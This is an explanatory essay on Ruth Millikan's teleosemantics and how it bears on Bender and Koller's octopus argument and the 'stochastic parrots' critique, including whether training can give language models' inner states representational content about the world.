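# Ruth Millikan's Teleosemantics and the Octopus and "Stochastic Parrots" Critiques of Language Models

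## What do the octopus argument and the "stochastic parrots" paper claim?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and their answers usually read as if someone who understood the words had written them. Linguists and philosophers disagree about whether that impression is right. Some ask whether a model's inner workings represent the world, and others ask whether its sentences mean anything or only look meaningful to readers.

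Two papers framed the dispute. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an eavesdropping octopus to argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding). In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", a name many critics now use ("stochastic" means governed by probability).

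Both papers tie meaning to what speakers intend. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan instead offers a version of teleosemantics, a family of theories on which the meaning of a state or sign depends on the function for which selection favoured it, or the system that makes or uses it. They take biology as their model, where hearts are for pumping blood because selection favoured them for doing so. Philosophers have used these theories both to support the two critiques and to resist them.

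### How a language model learns

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages, the first of which is pre-training. The model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in the text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's numerical settings slightly to shrink the penalty and repeats this across trillions of tokens, without anyone showing the model what a word refers to.

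After pre-training, a model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Post-training closes much of that gap. Developers show the model examples of the answers they want and reward answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs correctly.

Bender and Koller wrote about the first stage. They used "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text. Bender and colleagues kept that usage in 2021 and included systems that predict missing text from the words on both sides of it.

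### Form, intent and meaning

The 2020 paper's argument depends heavily on how it defines form and communicative intent. Form is any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker aims to convey to a hearer by using an expression. The speaker may want to pass on information, get something done or just be sociable. Bender and Koller hold that communicative intents are about something outside language, which can be abstract or imaginary, like a bank account or a world in a novel.

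Bender and Koller then define meaning as a relation, *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents. *M* contains the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which someone can use expression *e* to convey intent *i*. For example, "Open the window!" can convey the wish that a particular hearer open a particular window, among other intents. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*.

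Conventional meaning lies between the two, and it is the part that stays constant whenever people use an expression. A language such as English supplies a second relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, which pairs expressions with their conventional meanings. A speaker picks words whose conventional meaning suits the intent. The hearer recovers that meaning, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker to work out the intent. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Bender (2026) illustrated the difference between conventional meaning and what a hearer infers. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks a friend if it is raining. The friend says yes. If the questioner takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, the friend can fairly reply that he didn't say that.

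Bender and Koller argue that conventional meaning does not solve the problem for a text-only learner, because it too must connect with something beyond language. They leave open what conventional meanings are, but require them to have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world.

For Bender and Koller, meaning is a relation between expressions and something that is not an expression. Pre-training data contain only expressions, so they are missing one side of every pair. Bender and Koller conclude that a system with only form to learn from cannot, even in principle, learn meaning.

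That step also assumes that nobody could reconstruct the missing side from the side that is there. People often work out a cause from its traces, and coconuts plainly influence how people write about them. Bender and Koller think such reconstruction is hopeless for a learner that has no way to form and test guesses about what speakers intend. They use the octopus example to make this persuasive.

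### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands. Each finds a telegraph left by earlier visitors, and they begin exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent deep-sea octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can never see either island, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns. He notices that some words appear in similar contexts and treats them as roughly interchangeable, and in time he can accurately predict how B will reply to A. But he could not pick out the coconut from a row of objects placed in front of him.

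One day O, feeling lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B. How long he can fool A depends on what A wants to talk about.

At first the conversation is small talk about island life. Bender and Koller accept that O might manage this well, because such chat mostly serves to keep two people company and replies only need to fit what came before. They therefore concede that a system that has learned only form can be a passable chatbot.

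Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends detailed building instructions and asks how B's own attempt went and what could be improved. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so he could not build one even if he had the means to do so underwater. He replies with general praise, based on how B used to answer similar-looking messages. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say this would be because she alone gave the reply its meaning.

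Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon from them. A useful answer now requires matching words to real things, as well as reasoning and inventiveness, and O can't give one. A would then discover the deception, if the bear did not eat her first. Bender and Koller also tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and its continuations would not have helped A.

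### The prediction and the claim about meaning

The story mixes a prediction with a claim about meaning. The prediction is that O will fail at tasks that depend on what words refer to. The claim is that O's messages have no meaning, and would have none even if A never noticed the switch.

The prediction has turned out wrong for language models. Current chatbots routinely suggest how to use sticks against a bear or how to improve a catapult. The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the prediction fails even for models trained only on text, some of which can explain how to build a catapult. One of Gyges's examples is an early version of GPT-4, supposedly trained on text alone, which researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed arranging the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid, then laying the laptop flat on the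 eggs, the bottle on the laptop and the nail on the bottle cap.

Bender and Koller considered whether a vast amount of text might be enough to learn meaning, and said that the amount did not matter. People keep having new things to say, they argued, so an octopus that had not learned meaning would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of message and reply. No store of memorized pairs could answer requests that nobody has worded before, but language models answer them aptly, so they work in some other way.

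Still, the strongest current models are a poor test of learning from form alone, because developers also train them on images and reward them for good answers. Older text-only models give cleaner evidence. Gyges grants that these did not generally excel at such tasks, but some success is enough to refute a prediction of failure in principle.

Good answers do not by themselves refute the claim about meaning. Suppose O had telegraphed a workable design for a spear and A had lived. Her survival would show that the message was useful to someone who knows English, but not that O meant anything by it, just as her pleasure at the praise for her catapult did not show that O meant anything by the praise. On Bender and Koller's definition, O meant something only if the message expressed an intent about sticks and bears, and one can imagine O sending the same words without that intent.

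The failure of the prediction does cost them something, though. The bear was supposed to make the absence of meaning visible. Without it, the claim about meaning leans much harder on the definitions, and this is where Gyges attacks, calling the argument circular: if meaning is by definition a tie to something outside language, and the data contain only language, the conclusion follows trivially. I

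t does not quite follow, because the data might still carry enough traces of the outside world for a learner to recover the tie. But whether they do is a question about text and learning, and a story about an octopus cannot settle it.

### The stochastic parrot

Bender and colleagues adopted the 2020 argument and added an explanation of why people find machine text meaningful. When humans communicate, they rely on common ground and on guesses about each other's beliefs and intentions. Even with a writer they have never met, readers build a partial picture of who wrote the words and what that person took for granted. They do the same when the text comes from a machine, so the coherence they find in a model's output is, in the paper's phrase, "in the eye of the beholder". If nobody meant anything by the text, the reader's sense of an implied meaning is an illusion.

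"Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how they combine "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Haphazardly" is the weakest word in the definition, since pre-training is meant to make the choice of the next token as little haphazard as possible. The argument depends on the lack of reference to meaning.

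They also deny that a model's text is grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The internet is full of people sharing thoughts with each other, but the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in a sympathetic line-by-line reading, argues that the data preserve the surface of those exchanges and lose the intent behind them. But he finds the denial about the reader's state of mind hard to accept, because companies tune their models' answers to an imagined reader, partly through human ratings.

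One of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong when readers supply the intent. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, after machine translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew. The man had a communicative intent, but the police inferred a different one from the fluent translation.

Most of the paper is about whether language models can be too big. The largest had grown from 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.57 trillion in about two years. Bender and colleagues discuss the energy and money that training consumes, and who bears the environmental harm. They argue that text scraped from the internet overrepresents dominant viewpoints, including racist and misogynistic ones, and they recommend collecting only as much data as developers can afford to document. These concerns do not depend on the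 parrot definition, because a model that understood language could still be wasteful and biased.

### How far the argument reaches

Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to learning from form alone. If a learner also gets data that connect form with something else, they wrote, "meaning can conceivably be learned", to the extent that those data represent communicative intent. In their example, a learner that sees only Java code has no access to what the code does. If the collection includes unit tests, small programs that state what result other code should give, the learner has what they called partial grounding.

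Gyges concludes that the argument now counts in favour of today's models, since developers train them on pictures paired with text and on rewards from running code, proof checkers and human judges. That conclusion is too strong, because passing a test gives information about what a program does but little about objects such as coconuts, and a human rating may record only that an answer pleased someone. But Gyges is right that applying the 2020 conclusion to such models requires further argument. What post-training adds depends on the details of the training signal.

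Bender does not supply that further argument in her more recent statements. In her February 2026 lecture, she restated the original case, saying that language models learn by string prediction, that "their only input is form", and that the octopus learns only patterns in form. She also mentioned, as an example of hidden human labour, that OpenAI had 260 physicians annotate 600,000 model outputs for a health product, but she did not discuss whether such feedback could connect a model's words with anything. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender 2026), a reference article from January, groups language models with image and video generators as "synthetic media generating machines". This classifies them by what they produce and does not address the effect of mixed training data.

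In practice, Bender applies the critique to commercial chatbots, all of which have been through post-training. At a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball. This is untenable as a claim about how often chatbots are right, because they are right far more often than a toy that gives random answers. It is more plausible as a claim that nothing in the system aims at the truth.

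One of Bender's arguments could cover post-trained models because it doesn't depend on their being trained only on form. A footnote in the 2021 paper considers systems that steer a model's output towards chosen styles or topics. Bender and colleagues deny that such steering amounts to communicative intent. Their test is whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. They could say the same of post-training, which also steers output. The lecture's slogan that "the meaning is not in the text" fits this argument, since it locates meaning in what people do together with words. In an interview for WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, Bender likewise objected to reducing human speech to "just its observable form". On this view, a model could process any number of photographs and still mean nothing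 by its output, because it takes no part in that joint activity.

The case against language models therefore rests on two premises, either of which could be false while the other is true. The first is that meaning requires communicative intent. Bender and Koller's own notion of conventional meaning gives some reason to doubt this, since "coconut" seems to keep its English meaning whoever types it, and Millikan rejects the idea that speakers' intentions give words their meaning. The second premise is that text gives a learner no access to what words are about. If this is false, a model might represent coconuts, ropes and bears internally even though it never intends to tell anyone about them.

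## What gives a thought or a word its meaning on Millikan's account?

Ruth Millikan set out her theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and refined it over the next four decades. It starts from the functions of things like hearts and uses them to explain both thoughts and words. None of the works listed in her *Curriculum Vitae* (Millikan, 2024) has a title about language models, and she has no known remarks on the subject elsewhere. Other people have applied her theory to these models.

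### Proper functions

A proper function is, roughly, the effect that explains why a thing exists. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) describes two ways for a thing to have one.

One way an item can get a proper function is by copying. An item *A* has the proper function *F* if it is a copy of earlier items that did *F*, they did *F* partly because of features *A* shares with them, and *A* exists because they did *F*. Your heart has the function of pumping blood because your ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors pass on the genes for building hearts. Their hearts also made a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help spread the genes, so making it is not a function of the heart.

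An item can also inherit a function from whatever produced it. If a device has the function *F*, and normally performs it by producing things like *A*, then *A* has *F* as a derived proper function. Even something new can therefore have a function. For example, a bee's dance that no bee has danced before still has a function because the mechanism that produced it has one.

Neither definition requires that *A* can do *F*. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping because of its history. Millikan counts this as a large advantage over accounts based only on what a thing can do now. The philosopher Robert Cummins, for example, identified an item's function with a capacity that contributes to some larger system. On that account, clouds arguably have the function of making rain, while the diseased heart has lost its function. For Millikan, an item can have a function even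 if it usually fails to perform it. Most mating displays may attract no mate, but their function is still to attract one.

### Producers, consumers and the bee dance

A theory of meaning has to allow for mistakes, and the simplest theories don't. Suppose that a mental state means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox has caused her state, the state must mean "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to every apparent error, because whatever causes the state is included in its meaning.

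A stricter correlation does not explain how a representation can be false. The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that an event indicates a condition only if the condition holds and its probability, given the event, is 1. By that definition, nothing can indicate falsely. Dretske therefore also appealed to functions, proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

Millikan treats every representation as a sign that passes from a producer to a consumer. The producer is the mechanism that makes the sign, and the consumer is the one that uses the sign to guide its own activity. The two may belong to different animals or to the same one, but natural selection or learning must have fitted them to work together. The sign's content is the condition that must hold in the world for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains its past successes.

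A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees watch and then fly off to look for it. The dancer is the producer and the watching bees are the consumers. To find out what a dance means, one first asks what the watchers' response is for, which is getting to nectar. One then asks how earlier bees managed this on the occasions that helped their kind survive. They flew in a direction and for a distance that depended on the dancer's "waggle run", and there was nectar where they arrived. The mapping can be written as follows, for a run with direction *θ* and length *ℓ*, danced at place *p* and time *t*:

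(*θ*, *ℓ*, *p*, *t*) → nectar at time *t*, in direction *r*(*θ*) and at distance *d*(*ℓ*) from *p*

The rule covers a family of dances, and a change in the run corresponds to a change in where the nectar should be. So even a dance that no bee has performed before has a definite content.

This account explains how a dance can be false. If someone has mown the meadow since the dancer left it, the dance still means that there is nectar there, because the rule comes from past successes. The dance is therefore false. It is false even if the misdirected bees happen to find other flowers and feed, because such lucky accidents do not explain why bees kept responding to dances.

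A sign does not have to be right most of the time to have a meaning. Beavers slap their tails on the water when they sense danger, and other beavers dive for cover. A needless dive wastes a little energy, but a missed warning can be fatal. The splash could therefore mean danger even if most splashes were false alarms, as long as enough were genuine to make diving worthwhile.

### The frog and the dark speck

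What the consumer needs is fairly clear for bees but more disputed for frogs. A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, most of which are insects. The producer is the frog's visual system, and the consumer is the machinery that fires the tongue. That machinery spread because it got food into frogs, and dark specks that were not food did nothing to help. On Millikan's account, the brain state that the visual system produces therefore means that there is frog food at that place and time, so a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has misrepresented it as food.

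The philosopher Karen Neander held instead that the content of a perceptual state depends on what the system that produces it responds to. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It cannot detect nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. For Neander, the state means that something small, dark and moving is there, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, even though it gets no food. On her account, a frog misrepresents when its visual system malfunctions, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand.

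Neander's answer fits better with the standard science of vision, in which brains represent the surface features of objects before any useful properties behind them. The philosopher Paul Pietroski made a similar point with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some kimu detect red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state means that there are no snorf around, even though a kimu might not recognize a snorf in front of it. Millikan accepted this result. She replied that being nutritious is invisible too, so a tortoise could never think of something as food if its thoughts could only be about what causes them.

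This reply is stronger for thoughts than for perception. Neander limited her theory to perceptual states, and nothing that happens tomorrow can cause a thought about tomorrow. Millikan's approach has an advantage for language because an account of language needs to cover such thoughts.

Millikan holds that a sign's producer helps fix its content, although many readers call hers a "consumer theory". One objection was that a frog gains nothing from an infected fly, so the frog's state should mean "food that is not infected". She answered that the visual system would then need the function of tracking infection, but it receives no signals that carry information about it. In *Beyond Concepts* (2017) she argued that signs carry natural information about their contents whenever the producer works in the way that explains its past success.

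The British philosopher Nicholas Shea also explains meaning partly by past success, but he does not require a separate producer and consumer, which makes his theory easier to apply to highly interconnected systems. He sets three conditions. First, the system must bring about some outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and under different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes would fail this test, while one that also responds to light would barely pass. Second, natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must have stabilized the outcome. Third, the system's inner parts must be related to the environment in a way the system can exploit. This relation may be a correlation, or a correspondence in structure like the one between a map and a town.

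Writers on language models often combine these ideas. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière require both a causal or informational link to the thing represented and a world-involving function, one whose success depends on how things are outside language. A model might meet such a combined requirement without having anything Millikan would recognize as a consumer, or it might have a consumer without meeting the requirement.

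### Words and grammatical moods

Millikan treats words and grammatical forms as she treats organs, because people copy them. In *Language Conventions Made Simple* (1998), she says that a convention is a pattern people reproduce partly because of precedent, and not just because it does its job better than the alternatives would. English speakers say "dog" because earlier speakers did, although "chien" would have worked equally well. A convention can exist even if most people don't follow it.

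A word or grammatical form stays in use because it has an effect that gives speakers reason to keep using it and hearers reason to keep responding to it. This effect is its stabilizing function. For the indicative mood, the form of plain statements such as "There is a bear behind you", the effect is a true belief in the hearer. Speakers would have little reason to make statements if nobody believed them, and hearers would stop believing statements that were hardly ever true. The imperative mood stays in use because hearers comply often enough.

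Like the bee dance, a statement depends on a mapping to perform its function. It leads hearers to true beliefs by corresponding to some state of affairs, which is its truth condition. If "Ginger" replaces "Fred" in "Fred is asleep", the sentence's truth depends on Ginger instead.

A linguistic form keeps its function even when it fails to perform it, just as a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. A lie is still in the indicative, and so is a true statement that nobody believes. Millikan also denies that looking like a word is enough to make something a word. If a glacier left scratches on a rock that looked exactly like "green", they would not be a word on her account, because they were not copied from earlier uses of the word.

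This brings her into conflict with the British philosopher Paul Grice. He explained what a speaker means in terms of the effect the speaker intends to have on a hearer, partly through the hearer's recognizing that intention. Bender and Koller's idea of communicative intent is close to this. For Millikan, a particular use of a sentence can have meaning without such an intention, because the meaning comes from the history of the words and grammar. A receptionist who has told forty callers that the doctor is away until Monday may no longer think about what they will believe. Her sentence still means that the doctor is away until Monday, and it is false if the doctor has come back early. A follower of Grice could say that she has a standing intention to inform people. Millikan can accept this, because what the sentence means does not depend on that intention.

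Millikan explains the meanings of thoughts and words separately, using the same concepts, rather than treating words as getting their meaning from thoughts. In her view, intentions have proper functions too, and what a person intends is what the intention has the function of bringing about.

*Conventions and belief-desire psychology* objects that Millikan's account of conversation underestimates how far the interests of speakers and hearers diverge, and how much people rely on one another's beliefs and desires to predict behaviour. This objection is reasonable when applied to what hearers infer beyond the words, such as the advice in Bender's umbrella example. It is less damaging to her account of conventional meaning, because a hearer who suspects a lie has to know what the sentence means before disbelieving it.

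### Concepts acquired through language

In *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), Millikan argues that a person can have a concept of a substance entirely through language. "Substance" is her word for anything one can encounter repeatedly and keep learning about, including individuals (Mama), materials (milk) and kinds (mice). Having a concept of a substance means being able to tell when different pieces of information are about that same substance, so that one can combine them. A person can do this by recognizing a face, a smell or a name. Most people come to think about molybdenum through its name, since few of them could identify the metal itself.

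The learner must therefore do more than repeat the name. She has to keep track of when it refers to the same thing, and not mix up two people called Jane. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan says that a person's concepts normally develop through dealings with the things themselves, or with other people who have dealt with those things or felt their effects. Millikan argues that a thought refers to something only because of a history of this sort. In her view, evolutionary history is also needed to settle how a person's learning determines what their thoughts are about.

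On Millikan's account, no particular way of recognizing a thing is essential to thinking or talking about it. Millikan (2010), in *On Knowing the Meaning; With a Coda on Swampman*, argues that speakers do not hand down shared methods for applying basic empirical words, and that a speaker's own methods do not fix what her words refer to. A forester who can spot an elm and a city dweller who has only read about elms can both use the word "elm" to mean elms. Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, called the theory in Millikan's 2000 book "radically externalist" because it makes concepts depend so heavily on what lies outside the thinker's head.

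But the molybdenum example concerns one concept at a time, so it does not show that a learner could get all of her concepts from words. Someone who learns about molybdenum from a book already has concepts of metal and weight, which she probably acquired by handling things.

### The Swampman objection

If meaning depends on history, a perfect copy of a person could have thoughts and words that mean nothing. In 1984 Millikan imagined molecules coming together by accident to form your exact physical double, and concluded that the double would have no beliefs, hopes or intentions. In a later, better-known version by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a replica of Davidson, which moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson also denied that this "Swampman" would mean anything by his words, but his reason was that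 Swampman had no personal past, while Millikan's was mainly that the double had no evolutionary history.

Many philosophers find this conclusion incredible. Swampman would chat with Davidson's friends, and they would notice no change. The objection is harder to dismiss if Swampman has conscious experiences, because when something looks red to him, he already seems to be representing it as red.

Millikan replied in 1989 that such intuitions are about the wrong thing. She offers a theory of what functions are, as a chemist offers a theory of what gold is, and fool's gold can deceive people who understand the word "gold" well. In the real world, nothing as intricately organized as a human body arises without a history of selection, so people sensibly treat organization as a sign of function. Swampman has that organization but no history of selection, so on her account he has no functions.

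Millikan later added the argument that Swampman's brain cannot work incorrectly, because nothing in his past determines what it is for. If someone made it into "good cannibal soup", that would be as much its function as thinking. She sees no sense in calling what the brain does thinking if there is no difference between doing it correctly and incorrectly.

Her opponents can reply that Swampman's thoughts are about Davidson's wife because he would normally respond to her when she appeared. Millikan asks which possible situations count. He might mistake her sister for her in the garden, meet a stranger in Australia who looks just like her, or need glasses to recognize anyone. Her opponents could exclude these cases by considering only normal conditions, but she argues that the conditions that are normal for using a concept depend on how the person acquired it, and Swampman never acquired any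 concepts. She admits that this puts the burden of proof on the other side and is "not the best way of arguing". Still, the difficulty is real. An appeal to Swampman's present abilities needs more defense than it first seems to, although this does not remove the worry about consciousness.

Some philosophers avoid the problem by giving up the historical account of functions. Bence Nanay, for instance, ties a trait's function to what would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman can have functions from the start. On Millikan's account, we can never tell from fluent behaviour alone whether a system means anything. Unlike Swampman, a language model has a history, because training shaped it, but we still have to work out what functions that training gave it.

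### The critics' two premises

Millikan rejects the premise that meaning requires communicative intent, at least as a general condition. A bee's dance can be true or false whether or not the bee intends to communicate, and a sentence does not need an accompanying intention to have meaning either.

Millikan partly agrees with the critics' premise that text gives a learner no access to what words are about. She agrees that content needs a relation to the world, and that patterns among words are not enough to provide one. But the relation need not be perceptual, and a learner can acquire it through what other people say. Whether a language model acquires it depends on whether training gives the model's inner states functions that involve things such as coconuts and bears, or only functions that involve the words for them.

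## Can a model trained on text have inner states that represent the world?

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) used a teleosemantic theory to argue that a pure language model cannot represent things such as skin or rashes, but that a chatbot might. On this theory, what inner states represent depends on what the whole system is for. If the system needs information about certain things to do its job, the inner states that help it do that job by carrying the information represent those things.

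The job of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was to continue text in a probable way. That takes information about which words tend to follow which, so Butlin concluded that GPT-3 could represent the word "rash" but not a rash. A medical chatbot's job is to work out what is wrong with a patient, and it will usually fail if its record of the patient's symptoms is wrong. Its states could therefore represent a real rash, even though it receives only the patient's typing.

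Butlin was not convinced that GPT-3 represented facts about the world, even though it correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test without seeing any examples first. If GPT-3 answers that Richard I was king of England before John, it may represent only that sentences to this effect are common. This would also explain why such models repeat popular misconceptions. He also did not think that people could give GPT-3 a representational function just by using it to answer questions, because in his view such functions depend only on the purposes that shaped how a system was made.

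Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified his position. Butlin's distinction between language models and chatbots is hard to apply now, because developers make a chatbot by giving a language model further training. We have to ask what functions each stage of training produces.

### Two conditions

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes the most detailed case that some language models represent the world. Its title adapts the name of a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Suppose someone tried to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written in Chinese. Every entry would lead only to more Chinese words. A language model seems to be in a similar position, though it works with vectors, which are lists of numbers.

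The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about. An inner state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a system meeting both conditions understands anything or has a mind.

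The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because the information can come through other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium, which, like Millikan's molybdenum, most people know only through what others say. They see a language model as one more link in such a chain of information. In a 2026 blog post looking back on the paper, they grant that a model depends completely on these chains, which makes it very different from an animal.

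The second condition is harder to meet. Smoke carries information about fire, but nothing selected smoke for doing so. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection, because settings that reduce the model's errors tend to persist while others change. Genetic mutations are random, whereas a training program calculates which way to adjust each setting, but they think this difference doesn't matter because evolution and training both create a standard for working properly. That seems right, and teleosemantic theories already allow learning to create functions. It is harder to determine what training selects *for*.

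### Selection by human judges

Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main argument on post-training. In their toy example, human judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. A method called direct preference optimization then adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more probable. For each pair, the penalty is

−log *σ*(*β*[*g*(preferred) − *g*(rejected)])

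where *g* is the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become since tuning began. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant *β* affects how far the model can move from its original behaviour. The penalty starts at about 0.7 and shrinks as the model comes to favour the preferred answer.

Inner states that carry information about the world help the model produce true answers, so tuning strengthens their influence. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this gives the states the function of tracking the world, even if they sometimes fail to perform it. They add that helpfulness and harmlessness, two other common aims of post-training, also depend on the world outside language.

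But the facts do not appear in the formula, and they affect training only through the judges' choices. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world.

A case where the judges share a false belief shows the difference. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and their beliefs are correct in 980 cases. In the other 20 they share a mistake, such as thinking that the colour red enrages bulls (bulls react to the cape's movement). Suppose also that two inner states can influence the model's answers. State *T* tracks which answer is true, and state *B* tracks which answer people like the judges believe. In the 980 cases, both states favour the preferred answer. In the other 20, *T* favours the answer the judges reject, so the training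 program weakens *T*'s influence and strengthens *B*'s. If the network can compute both equally easily, it will end up relying on *B*.

A defender could reply that *T* might survive if it is simpler to compute, and that judges usually prefer an answer because it is true. This reply is strongest when judges look things up, because the facts then affect their choices directly. It is weaker when they rely on what they already believe, because they will approve a widely shared mistake just as they would a truth. The toy example avoids this problem by assuming that the judges reward accuracy. Real judges often cannot check an answer, so ordinary preference tuning is better described as selecting for agreement with human beliefs.

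Even representing people's beliefs about bulls would take a model beyond form, because those beliefs are not themselves patterns of words. But a state that represents those beliefs does not represent how bulls behave. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system may not need states directed at the world to have some abilities that concern it, including understanding.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. He argues that the theory became credible by explaining animals that had to feed and flee, whereas a language model's selection history is connected to the world only through human raters. Relying on other people's contact with the world can't be disqualifying by itself, since people can think about uranium without having handled it. The objection is stronger when the raters may be wrong and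 nothing in training would expose the mistake.

### Rewards from running code

Some rewards do expose such mistakes, for example those based on whether a model's code passes a test. Coelho Mollo and Millière built their argument around human preferences, but it can be extended to these rewards.

Suppose everyone who has written about a software function believes that it returns names in alphabetical order, when it actually returns them in the order users entered them. A program that relies on this belief will fail its test, so training that rewards passing tests will weaken the model's states that track what programmers believe and strengthen those that track what the function does. The strengthened states have a much better claim to represent something outside text, because the reward depends on the function's actual behavior, however many programmers are wrong about it.

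The gain is limited to what the test covers, though, and if the test contains an error, training reinforces whatever passes it. Proof checkers are a less clear case because they only check whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Success there depends on the proof's form, and whether it also depends on anything else is a matter of what one thinks mathematics is about.

### What pre-training selects for

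Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that next-token prediction can be enough on its own. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations. A model of limited size cannot memorize every description, so it can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation the text describes.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model from 2023. Li and colleagues trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, separate programs that predict some fact from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Goldstein and Levinstein recount that the probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of only 1.7%.

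That result alone does not show that the model used a representation of the board, because the activations might record only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could compute the position from that list. To test this, the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a disc, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. A second team, Nanda and colleagues, found that the model encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view, and that flipping "yours" to "mine" changed its predictions to match.

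Lin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Such rules could still use information about the board, so the finding casts more doubt on whether the model reasons in a simple, general way than on whether it tracks the position.

A bigger difficulty is that the moves and the rules together determine the position, so a sceptic can say that the model represents a complicated fact about the list of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves compare the rules of Othello to a grammar. They report another experiment, by Shai and colleagues in 2024, that partly answers this objection. The researchers generated sequences with a process that moved between hidden states, which never appeared in the sequences. Models trained on the sequences came to encode how probable each hidden state was. Goldstein and Levinstein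 use this result to answer the octopus argument, since a sufficiently capable octopus could likewise form hypotheses about what produced the messages.

Ordinary text, however, comes directly from a writer, who may be wrong. To predict the next sentence of a pamphlet by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, a model needs to track what that person believes. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a blog post about interpreting models' inner workings, similarly argues that a model that writes that the Earth is flat may be predicting well, even though a reader can call the statement an error. Pre-training encourages a model to track the Earth's shape only to the extent that the shape affects what people write.

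*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* draws the stronger conclusion that the states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together. This seems too strong for Othello-GPT and the hidden-state experiment, where the models tracked whatever generated the sequences. It is more plausible for ordinary text, but even there the states might instead represent the people who produced the words.

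Newer findings about large models do not settle the question. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2, a text-only model from Meta. But *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a map-like structure inside a model represents real places only if the model uses the structure's correspondence to those places in a way that explains its success at a task. It is unclear whether a model that handles only text has tasks of the right kind.

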